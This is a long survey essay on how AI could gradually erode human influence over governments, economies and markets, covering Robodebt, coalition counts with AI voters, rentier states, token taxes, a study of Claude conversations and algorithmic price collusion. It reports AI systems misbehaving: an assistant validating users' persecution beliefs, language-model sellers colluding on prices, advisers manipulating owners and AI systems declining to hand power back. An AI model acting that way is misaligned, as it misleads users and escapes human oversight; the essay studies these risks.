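Officials may still have been trying to please their ministers. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, quotes the commissioner's dismay at "the lengths to which public servants were prepared to go to oblige ministers". A minister who wants savings does not have to ask for an unlawful scheme if officials guess what will please him. In Block's account, politicians similarly court investors who have not asked for anything.

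The anti-corruption inquiry blamed Withnell's conduct partly on a rushed timetable, unreasonable pressure from a superior and his branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law. These conditions help explain why he was tempted to hide a legal problem, though they did not force him to, and they also made honest mistakes more likely. The inquiry thought competent, independent legal advice would very probably have stopped the scheme from going ahead without a change in the law. Such advice, the most useful safeguard, would have protected against both mistakes and deception.

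### Counting who can decide

Robodebt's arithmetic was simple enough to check with a pocket calculator, but it is harder to tell who is deciding when AI systems recommend, rank or negotiate. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure this using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions.

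In the classical version of this theory, each voter ranks a set of options. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters* (2023) sets out a framework in which any combination of rankings is possible. A coalition of voters is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux add AI systems to the decision-makers, then track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

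On a panel of five officials that decides by majority, any three can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If software takes over some of the work and the agency cuts the panel to three, two people are enough. Moon and Boudreaux use the term "human disenfranchisement" for this decline in the number of people who take part in decisions.

The agency might instead keep five seats but give some to AI systems, which is called AI enfranchisement. With one AI system on the panel, only four of the ten minimal coalitions consist entirely of people. With two, only one does, so the three officials must be unanimous to win without an AI system's support. With three, the officials can no longer win without that support, and the AI systems win whenever they all agree. Few agencies would give software a formal vote, but some rules have a similar effect. For example, requiring both an officer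 and a fraud model to approve a payment gives the model a veto.

The third route is agenda control. The panel can keep all five officials and still lose influence if AI systems choose which options reach it.

Moon and Boudreaux's main formal result is that the erosion has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If that coalition contains only AI systems, people decide nothing. But a human dictator also fits this description, as does a jury that must be unanimous, since its only decisive coalition is the whole jury. An agency would therefore have to look at who belongs to the coalition as well as how many coalitions remain.

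Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) gives three reasons why people could not leave the end state, which the mathematics does not explain. The AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be expensive and complicated. These predictions are plausible, but they need evidence from real organisations. Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) simulates a similar process. Institutions in the simulation lose the ability to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some safeguards. These figures follow from the equations Sahoo chose, not from measurements of any agency, so they are no basis for a forecast.

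Counting coalitions also has a practical problem, because an official who approves everything the software recommends still formally has a vote. To know whether she is really deciding, an auditor has to find out what she would do if the software were wrong.

### How the order of votes can pick the winner

Suppose three officials must choose whether to check benefit claims by phone, letter or home visit. From best to worst, the first official ranks them phone, letter, visit; the second ranks them letter, visit, phone; and the third ranks them visit, phone, letter. Phone beats letter by two votes to one, because the first and third officials prefer it. Letter beats visit with the votes of the first and second, and visit beats phone with the votes of the second and third. Whichever option they choose, a majority would prefer one of the others.

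If the officials vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the order alone determines the result:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

The option that enters last always wins. Suppose an AI assistant schedules the votes so that the meeting finishes as early as possible. The cost estimate for home visits takes longest to prepare, so the assistant holds the vote between the other two options first. Home visits enter last, and the agency adopts them. If the estimate for phone calls had taken longest, the agency would have adopted phone calls. The assistant has determined how the agency treats its claimants, although its only goal was to save time. A manager who noticed this could use it deliberately, by delaying the estimate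 for her favourite option.

Officials who know each other's rankings can vote tactically. When A faces B first, the first official can see that A would then lose to C, her least favourite option. If she votes for B, B wins both rounds. The order still matters, because if B faced C first, tactical voting would make C the winner.

Such cycles are probably uncommon. If every ranking were equally likely, three people choosing among three options would produce a cycle one time in 18. In most other cases one option beats both of its rivals, and the order of the votes makes no difference if people vote sincerely. An assistant that draws up the shortlist has more influence than one that sets the order of the votes. If all three officials liked phone calls best, phone calls would win in any order, but they would lose if the assistant left them off the shortlist. Boudreaux told RAND that this kind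 of influence would be practically invisible, because people would not know about the options the AI had left out.

People may resist suggestions they recognise as coming from AI. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants were less willing to adopt a partner's expression if they judged the partner to be an AI, and more willing if the expression was close to the group's norm. The experiment did not involve officials choosing policies, but it suggests that labelling AI-written options could make people more careful. It also suggests that a conventional shortlist would meet less resistance than a strange one, even if both left out the best option.

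### How much governments have delegated

Official inventories show that governments are using more AI, but not how much authority they have given it. The US Government Accountability Office reported in July 2025 that 11 federal agencies listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Their uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. These figures are already old for such a fast-moving technology. They also count each system as one use, whether it summarises emails or flags thousands of claims.

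Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 accusations that the software had made without staff and found that 93% were wrong. Reviewers also overturned a large share of the accusations in which staff had taken part, so involving staff was not enough to make the process reliable.

Officials do not always defer to software. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2022) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. They found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually cautious, because they took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. A short experiment also cannot show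 whether officials would keep checking an algorithm's advice after several years without problems.

### Signs that officials have stopped deciding

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the AI handles, though all three measures can be misleading. He cares most about the trend, because each step may look reasonable on its own.

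A falling override rate may mean that staff have stopped checking, or that the software has improved. Even a steady rate doesn't show that staff are checking carefully. If the software gets five cases in every 100 wrong, careful officials would override those five. Officials who picked five cases at random would have the same override rate, but they would catch only one error in 20 and overturn some correct decisions. An agency can test how well its staff check by adding cases with known errors and counting how many they find. It also has to count the cases that no official sees. In Robodebt, the worst decisions concerned people who had not replied, and no officer had to review those decisions before the demand went out.

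Less time per decision may mean that officials are rushing or that the software has saved them typing, and the average time does not show which. An official who spends one minute on each of 90 simple cases and half an hour on each of ten difficult ones averages 3.9 minutes. A colleague who spends 3.9 minutes on every case has the same average but is probably neglecting the difficult ones. Officials can easily meet a required minimum time by leaving a file open on the screen.

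A list of delegated tasks can make an important delegation look minor. Robodebt's software did a division and a comparison, which would hardly stand out on such a list. The harm came from a rule that counted a citizen's failure to respond against them. Agencies should therefore record, for each system, what happens to a person if no official steps in, and whether the software filters the cases or options that officials see.

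Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. Each year, a benefits agency could have its staff decide a random sample of claims without the software, then compare their accuracy and speed with earlier years. The agency could then detect a loss of skill before an emergency exposed it. But the exercise takes staff time, which is usually what the agency bought the software to save, and cancelling it does no visible harm until the software fails.

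## How AI could end the dependence of economies and states on people

A benefits agency that lets software decide claims still needs people, because taxes on their work pay for much of its budget. The government above it needs their votes and, in an emergency, enough of them willing to serve as police officers or soldiers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if AI removed these needs too. They argue that people's loss of influence could be permanent even if nobody planned it. Their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave this hypothesis its name.

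Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He observed that machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that are quick to measure. A police chief can count reported crimes every month, but she can't so easily tell whether people are safer. Software that searches for ways to lower the count may do so by discouraging complaints instead of preventing crime. Officials can correct such failures by choosing better measures, until the systems become too complicated for them to follow. Christiano expected people to get richer during much of this decline, and thoughtful observers to disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. He assumes that developers fail to make AI systems try to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues drop that assumption, because they think people could lose influence even if every system did what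 its owner told it to.

### Why institutions serve people

People vote, strike and boycott to make institutions serve them. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' need for people may matter more, though it gets less notice. A company needs workers, so it pays wages. The workers spend their wages on what they want, which gives other companies a reason to grow coffee and build houses. A government that needs skilled taxpayers and loyal soldiers has a reason to open schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police force, and they may refuse to shoot at a crowd that includes their relatives.

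Ideologies and customs, too, have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could produce such a belief, recommend it and repeat it to one another, it could last no matter how much it harmed people.

This account makes governments look kinder than they were. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose work Kulveit and colleagues cite, found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach children obedience. A government that needs people may therefore try to control them as well as serve them. The argument requires only the weaker claim that people gain some influence from being needed.

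### Why companies and governments would replace people

AI would remove the need for people if it could do nearly all work better or more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues assume that it eventually will be able to, and explain why companies and governments would then use it. A company can copy a trained system for the cost of the computing power, whereas a new employee may need years of training. Labour law and payroll taxes add to the cost of employees but hardly apply to software. Companies that kept people in charge would lose customers to those that did not. Governments face similar pressure from military rivals, and some will like the idea of officials that never take bribes or refuse an order.

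Expectations can speed up the end of this dependence on people. Students who think software will soon do all the accounting study something else, and employers stop training accountants. After a few years there are too few accountants to manage without the software, even if it turns out worse than everyone expected.

Wages might not give much warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Wages can rise partly because the tasks machines cannot yet do become more valuable. High wages in 2030 would therefore not refute the hypothesis, which makes it harder to test. But if people keep even a few essential tasks permanently, wages may never collapse.

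Voters and governments have restrained companies before and might do so again, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can also influence governments and voters. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape public policy and attitudes. A company that has replaced its staff with AI could spend the savings on lobbying against limits on automation, and then automate more. Attempts to fix these problems can also create new ones. Restricting harmful AI-made media gives government officials more say over what people may read, while giving voters more direct power also gives more power over policy to anyone who can manipulate them.

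### An economy that triples

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, with 60 going to workers as wages and 40 to owners as profits. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. AI then triples output, while total wages stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 |
| Profits | 40 | 240 |
| Tax on wages (30%) | 18 | 18 |
| Tax on profits (20%) | 8 | 48 |
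| Total tax revenue | 26 | 66 |
| Workers' share of revenue | 69% | 27% |

The workers are no poorer than before, but their share of national income has fallen from 60% to 20%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off while losing their share of influence. If every worker had refused to pay tax in the old economy, the government would have had only 8 to spend. In the new one, it would have 48, nearly twice its former budget.

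Workers can withhold their labour as well as tax revenue. A general strike in the old economy would have stopped the factories and wiped out the tax on profits too. In the new economy, a strike's effect depends on whether the machines can run without people. A few thousand electricians who keep the data centres working could have more influence than millions of taxpayers whose work nobody needs. The example also leaves out taxes on sales and property. In rich countries, personal income tax and social security contributions raise roughly half of all tax revenue, so governments depend less on wages than the first column suggests.

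Absolute disempowerment means becoming unable to meet basic needs, and it could happen even if wages don't fall. After tax, the workers in the example have 42. Suppose they spend 30 on food, housing and energy. If AI companies' demand for land and electricity doubles the prices of these necessities, the workers would need 60 to buy what they bought before, which they can't afford even though the economy is three times as large. The government could easily protect them with its extra revenue of 40, but it has less reason to do so than when it depended on them.

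### What oil has done to governments

Some governments, known as rentier states, already get most of their income from resources such as oil, which few of their citizens help to produce. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as evidence that governments become less responsive when they depend less on their citizens. They say little about the quality of this evidence, which political scientists have disputed for more than 20 years.

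In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income. Ross suggested that oil money lets a government keep taxes low, buy support and fund the forces that suppress its opponents. Oil may also make a country rich without moving its people into the educated, specialised jobs that helped people elsewhere to organise.

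Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011) that researchers who make such comparisons can mistake the effect of a country's history for the effect of its oil. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there, so comparing it with Denmark reveals little about the effect of oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, with some data from as early as 1800, to see whether they became less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. They found no such effect, and in many of their tests greater reliance on resources was associated with more democracy.

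Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in "The Big Oil Change" (2014) that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments took control of the industry in the 1970s. When they reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data to account for this, they found that since then oil had hindered transitions to democracy. A study of 166 countries, published the same year by David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Clark, partly explains the disagreement. It found that reliance on resources made dictatorships less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived.

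Norway fits this pattern. It was already a stable democracy when drillers found the large Ekofisk field in 1969. The state now takes 78% of companies' profits from its oil and gas and invests the money abroad through a public fund. Over time, it tries to spend no more from the fund than the fund is expected to earn. It still taxes wages and sales heavily, so it depends on its citizens' work.

Kuwait looks more like a case of relative disempowerment. Its citizens receive generous benefits and pay no income tax, so they had none to withhold when the emir suspended their elected parliament in May 2024 for up to four years. But Kuwait had relied on oil for decades while having one of the most assertive parliaments in the Gulf, so oil alone cannot explain why he acted then.

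The oil studies suggest that a stable democracy would probably survive a fall in workers' share of revenue, at least for a while. If people lost their democracy for some other reason, they might find it harder to win back. The comparison may understate the danger from AI, because oil states still need people as soldiers, police officers and clerks, and AI could replace them too. But it may also overstate the danger, because governments of oil states usually control the oil money, whereas most of the profits from AI may go to private companies, many of them abroad. A government that relies on taxing a few such companies depends on a small group of investors instead of millions of taxpayers, and those investors can constrain it without making any demands.

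### Who would own the machines

An online critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that this would disempower them all. AI systems don't earn wages either, so the income, including the 240 of profit in the example, goes to the owners of capital, who are human. The owners could let AI systems invest it without supervision, but competition would not force them to give it to the AI systems. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could make so many copies that pay fell to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI income at more than half and give the money to people. On this view, AI could make a few people extremely rich and powerful, but humanity as a whole would keep control of its wealth.

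Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital isn't enough to keep power when an economy grows quickly. England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were also people, so the example does not show that people can lose control of wealth altogether. Christiano's story comes closer to showing such a loss. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use their money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

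Ownership and control could also separate openly. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and appear in court. The owner would give an AI manager a digital certificate, and the law would recognise an action as the company's only if it was taken with that certificate. This is meant to make AI systems accountable, since courts could trace harm to a company and make it pay. But Arbel and colleagues expect that the companies that survive will generally pursue the goals of their senior AI managers.

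Under such a system, people could own every company and direct very few of them. Most shareholders in large companies don't direct them today, but they still receive dividends and can sell their shares. Owners would be in trouble only if they could not tell that an AI manager was cheating them, or could not replace it when they found out. Whether human ownership protects people therefore depends a good deal on whether the AI systems advising the owners are honest.

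### Transfers and token taxes

Most people own too little capital to live on, so they would have to rely on the government. In the example, the government could spend 26 on public services as before and pay the other 40 to the workers. Their income after tax would rise from 42 to 82, but nearly half of it would come from the state. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution protects people from the market by making them depend on the government just when the government needs them less. Officials could threaten to stop payments to a rebellious region, whose residents would have much less to threaten in return.

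People who depend on government payments can still have political power. Pensioners in many democracies live largely on such payments, and politicians are afraid to offend them. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court let the cut stand. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full amount, though the legislature mostly refused to fund it. The recipients had some protection, but only because their votes helped decide who governed.

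Governments would also need a way to collect the money. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper for a machine-learning conference, argues that researchers should study a "token tax". Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies commonly bill customers for them. Under a 10% tax, a company would owe the government ten cents for every dollar it charged for tokens. The country where people use the model would collect the tax, even if the model ran on computers elsewhere. That would help countries that use a lot of AI but have no large AI companies.

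A company could underreport its tokens to pay less tax, so Irwin and colleagues would require cloud providers to check the count. The provider would first try to verify it from outside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use, and if that failed too, it would inspect the inside of the system. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that people who run models on their own computers remain a problem. They also leave open how much of the tax companies would pass on to customers, and discuss whether the countries that lead in AI could block the tax.

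The tax would apply only to final consumption, because taxing AI that companies use in production could discourage investment. It would probably not cover an accounting system that replaced a company's clerks. If consumers in the example spent 50 on AI services, a 10% tax would raise 5, a small addition to revenue of 66. Irwin and colleagues say that other proposals, such as higher taxes on company profits, might raise more but could discourage innovation more.

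One advantage of taxing final consumption rather than profits is that it gives the government a reason to care whether ordinary people have money to spend. But if they get that money from the government, the tax only takes back part of what the government paid them. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to act for their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing AI revenue to pay people and support human work. They expect measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it.

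### Whether honest AI would be enough

If developers solve alignment, AI systems could warn people who are about to lose control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the largest AI companies would have truthful, extremely capable advisers and would want to know if they were about to lose power. Because these leaders are few and deal with one another repeatedly, they should be able to agree on limits. The critique's guess is that everyone losing power despite technical alignment is about ten times less likely than some people gaining extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. Both of those outcomes are serious, but the first leaves some people in charge and the second requires misaligned AI.

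The critique also denies that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice has more control over her health than one who refuses it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

This is a good answer to people who treat every delegated decision as a loss, but it is less convincing when the owners of AI systems have conflicting aims. A bank's directors might learn from a loyal AI system that automating all lending will eventually leave the public with no say over credit. They may believe this and automate anyway, because their rivals will. Citizens' own AI advisers, which Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose, could explain to people why they have lost influence, but the explanation would not give them anything to bargain with.

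The critique tries to improve the hypothesis by assuming AI that is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. In its scenario, about 20 leading AI companies operate in several competing blocs. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies put less effort into making AI truthful. People who worry about this start fewer AI companies and control a shrinking share of the economy. The others come to believe that it is fine for AI systems to use resources for their own purposes. The critique argues that this halfway state is unlikely to last, because very capable AI systems would spend years working on alignment. They would probably either solve it or be so misaligned that they sabotaged the work.

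Much of this disagreement is about who must lose influence for it to count as disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity as a whole could lose it. According to the critique, their mechanisms explain much more convincingly how most people could lose power while a small elite keeps it. An ordinary citizen might not notice much difference between the two outcomes. Even the critique's smaller claim concerns structural power, because the elite would only have to let markets and competition run their course, without seizing anything.

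People might also wait and deal with the problem when it appears. A gradual process gives them time to study it, and AI may help them find solutions that nobody can think of today. The risk is that people would later have to rely on votes, strikes and public pressure, which the process is expected to weaken. Governments could reduce that risk by deciding in advance which signs would make them act.

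### Resistance and what the hypothesis leaves out

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback loops that make the problem worse and say little about how people would resist. Yet English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers later attacked threshing machines. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks that AI may provoke more organised opposition than earlier machines did, because it threatens skilled professionals who know how to organise. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union's tradition of social protection could soften job losses, while China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI.

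The governor of Texas recently delayed data centres during an election campaign, so the objection is more than a historical analogy. But Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. Whether resistance succeeds probably depends on when it starts. Strikes work while employers need workers, and revolts threaten rulers while soldiers can change sides. People therefore have the most influence early on, when they have less reason to fight because they have lost little. If many jobs disappear well before governments can automate their armies and police, people could for a time have both a reason to resist and the power to do so.

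Critics also complain that the hypothesis is vague. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment, at least in military systems, still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, listing as open questions how to tell helpful uses of AI from those that displace human influence, and where the tipping points are. Without answers, a supporter could count almost any new use of AI as confirmation. Sienicki and Sienicki use a stricter definition, which requires a permanent loss.

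### Labour's share of income so far

Kulveit and colleagues propose labour's share of national income as one measure of disempowerment. They describe the American share as remarkably stable, at around 60% for over a century. But according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour's share of output in the business sector outside farming fell from above 60% in 2000 to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The two measures cover different parts of the economy, so their levels are not directly comparable. Worldwide, the International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that labour received 52.4% of income, down 1.6 percentage points since 2004.

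AI cannot have caused most of this fall, because much of it happened before companies had useful language models. Economists have blamed cheaper machinery, the move of production abroad and the growth of very profitable companies that employ few people for their size. The American share has fallen by less than half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that pace it would take about 80 years to fall to the 20% in the worked example, so the hypothesis requires a much faster decline.

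Employment data show some effect on young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of experienced workers held steady. If companies keep hiring fewer beginners, they may later lack experienced staff, as in the accountants' case. But one age group's difficulties are weak evidence of workers' overall influence.

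### Disempowerment in conversations with AI

The largest study of disempowerment in real AI use concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week of December 2025. The researchers used AI models to rate whether each conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements with the assistant's, or lead the user to hand over decisions that depend on personal values. They called this potential disempowerment because a transcript seldom shows what a person did afterwards. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

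Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with such a risk. In some of the conversations studied, the assistant agreed with users that family members or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

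They also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that did not reflect their values, for example by sending a message the assistant had written and then regretting it. The real rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following the assistant's advice may not come back to say so.

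In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, the study found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. They increased within the riskiest subjects as well, so a change in what people discussed cannot fully explain the rise. But different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Sharma and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right.

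Users gave potentially disempowering conversations more approval than average, although they disliked those in which they had acted against their own values. This supports part of the argument about competition. A company that trains its assistant to win immediate approval may unintentionally make it worse for users, and a more careful rival could lose customers. But the effect on training is uncertain. The researchers tested a model that scores answers for use in training, and its scores neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

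The study covers one company's product, and most of its evidence comes from conversations viewed in isolation. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked for that company, and the AI raters sometimes made mistakes. The study also provides little evidence about whether employers and governments still need people, since someone who lets Claude write a message to her boyfriend can still go on strike or vote against the government.

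Sharma and colleagues suggest how the two kinds of disempowerment might be connected. Before AI systems compete with people directly, people who use AI will compete with people who do not. If AI users win because they are faster, but their work reflects their values less, the economy could drift away from what people want even if people still held every job. The conversations do not show whether this is happening. To find out, researchers would have to compare the decisions people make at work with and without AI, and later ask them which ones they stand by.

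## What happens in markets where software already decides

Many companies already let software set their prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites research which found that more than a third of vendors of best-selling Amazon products had automated their prices by 2015. Around then, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), researchers began to discuss whether independent pricing programs could learn to keep prices above the competitive level. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high in this way without an agreement. Tacit collusion by pricing programs is the best-studied case of software producing a joint result that nobody agreed on.

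### Why a seller might not cut its price

Suppose four sellers all charge what a monopolist who owned all four would charge, and each earns 20 a day. One lowers its price and takes customers from the others, so that it earns 34 that day and they earn 8 each. If they respond by competing, all four earn 8. The first seller gains 14 on the day it cuts its price and loses 12 on each day of the price war, so by the second day of the war it is worse off than if it had kept its price. These figures are from the simulated market in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), rounded and multiplied by 100.

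Sellers who expect rivals to respond quickly to a price cut can keep prices high without ever speaking to each other. If rivals needed a week to notice a cut, the seller who made it would gain 98, and the price war would have to last more than eight days to cancel that gain. Economists worried about pricing software before they had much evidence because it can check rivals' prices constantly and respond at once.

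Researchers measure the result with a profit index, which divides the extra profit sellers earn above the competitive level by the extra profit a monopoly would earn. If sellers earn 28 where competition would give them 20 and a monopoly 30, the index is 8 divided by 10, or 0.8. The index doesn't measure how much customers lose, so it can fall even when they pay higher prices. This happens when sellers raise prices above the monopoly level, because they lose so many sales that their profit drops.

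### How a program learns to keep prices high

Calvano and colleagues simulated two sellers whose prices were set by programs using Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program has a table with 225 rows, one for every pair of prices the sellers might have charged in the last period, and 15 columns, one for each price it can charge next. Each of the 3,375 cells holds an estimate of the current and future profit from charging that price in that situation. At first, the program very often picks a price at random. Later it does so less often, and usually picks the price with the highest estimate in the row that matches the last period's prices.

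After each period the program updates the cell it has just used. It adds the profit it made to 95% of the highest number in its new row, then moves the cell's old number part of the way towards this total. Suppose the old number was 5, the profit was 0.3 and the highest number in the new row is 5.2. The total is 0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2 = 5.24. If the program moves the number 15% of the way, it rises from 5 to about 5.04.

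A price cut may bring a good profit today, but the rival tends to respond by cutting its own price, which leads to a situation where the program's profit estimates are low. Over many periods, the program's updates lower its estimate for the original cut as well. The programs had no instructions about retaliation and could not communicate.

Calvano and colleagues simulated 1,000 markets for each setting and found an average profit index between 0.7 and 0.9. The index was 0.85 in the setting they studied most closely, 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. To find out what kept prices up, they forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When they made the programs put much less weight on future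 profit, the index fell as low as 0.16, as one would expect if retaliation was sustaining the high prices.

### Whether the programs learn too slowly to matter

At a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which would take eight years for a shop that changed its prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged this problem, but pointed out that profits began to rise much earlier and that companies could train programs before using them. Training beforehand helped only partly, because each program had learned to coordinate with one particular rival. When they paired trained programs with new rivals, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite to the old level.

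Other economists doubt that all such results are collusion. Lee's survey of the dispute cites some who find that prices can stay high because programs stop experimenting before finding that a price cut would be profitable. Others find that the result depends on the program's design, particularly whether it also learns from the profits that other prices would have earned.

The forced price cuts answer the first criticism well for the markets Calvano and colleagues simulated, but high prices in other simulations may still come from a failure to learn. Customers pay the same whether prices stay high because of that failure or because of the threat of retaliation. The cause matters for predicting the effects of better software, which should correct the failure but may retaliate faster.

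### German petrol stations

German petrol stations must disclose their prices to a public database, so rivals can watch each other closely. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the database to study the software's effects.

They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes a day or faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the middle of 2017.

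Adopters may have differed from other stations in ways that also affected profit. To allow for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often helps pay for new technology. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in a summary that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. A margin is the price minus the station's costs, so if it had been 10 cents a litre, drivers paid 1.5 cents a litre more.

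The best evidence that the software weakened competition is that margins rose only at stations with local rivals. If the software had merely helped managers predict demand, stations without rivals should have gained as well. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and Clark and Ershov estimated that increase at almost 40%. A 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues had estimated 28% for places with two stations. Once every station in a local market had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase.

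The study doesn't establish whether the programs learned this response or their designers wrote it in, or whether neighbouring stations used the same product. It is still the strongest evidence from a real market, because the sellers had real customers and could have returned to their old pricing method.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without years of practice in a market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival companies over 300 periods. The researchers told each copy to maximise long-run profit and showed it recent prices and its own sales. They did not mention collusion or reveal that the rival was also software. Each copy could write plans for itself to use in the next period.

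The experiment used two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. In the runs with instructions that stressed long-run profit, both sellers earned profits close to a monopolist's. The other set included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Prices in those runs were lower, at about 1.69, but still well above the competitive level of 1.47. A price of 1.69 corresponds to a profit index of about 0.55.

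To test whether the written plans mattered, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced a plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set higher prices, by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about as much. In February 2026 they repeated the main experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and found an average profit that works out to an index of 0.43. GPT-5.2 still colluded, but less than GPT-4 had under the same instructions.

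Fish and colleagues point out that a merchant who wants to obey the law may not be able to tell that software is leading them into collusion. They asked GPT-4 whether it would do this to a seller, and it answered that it would not.

Most of these experiments used identical sellers, which real markets rarely have. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to care about long-term profit.

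| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
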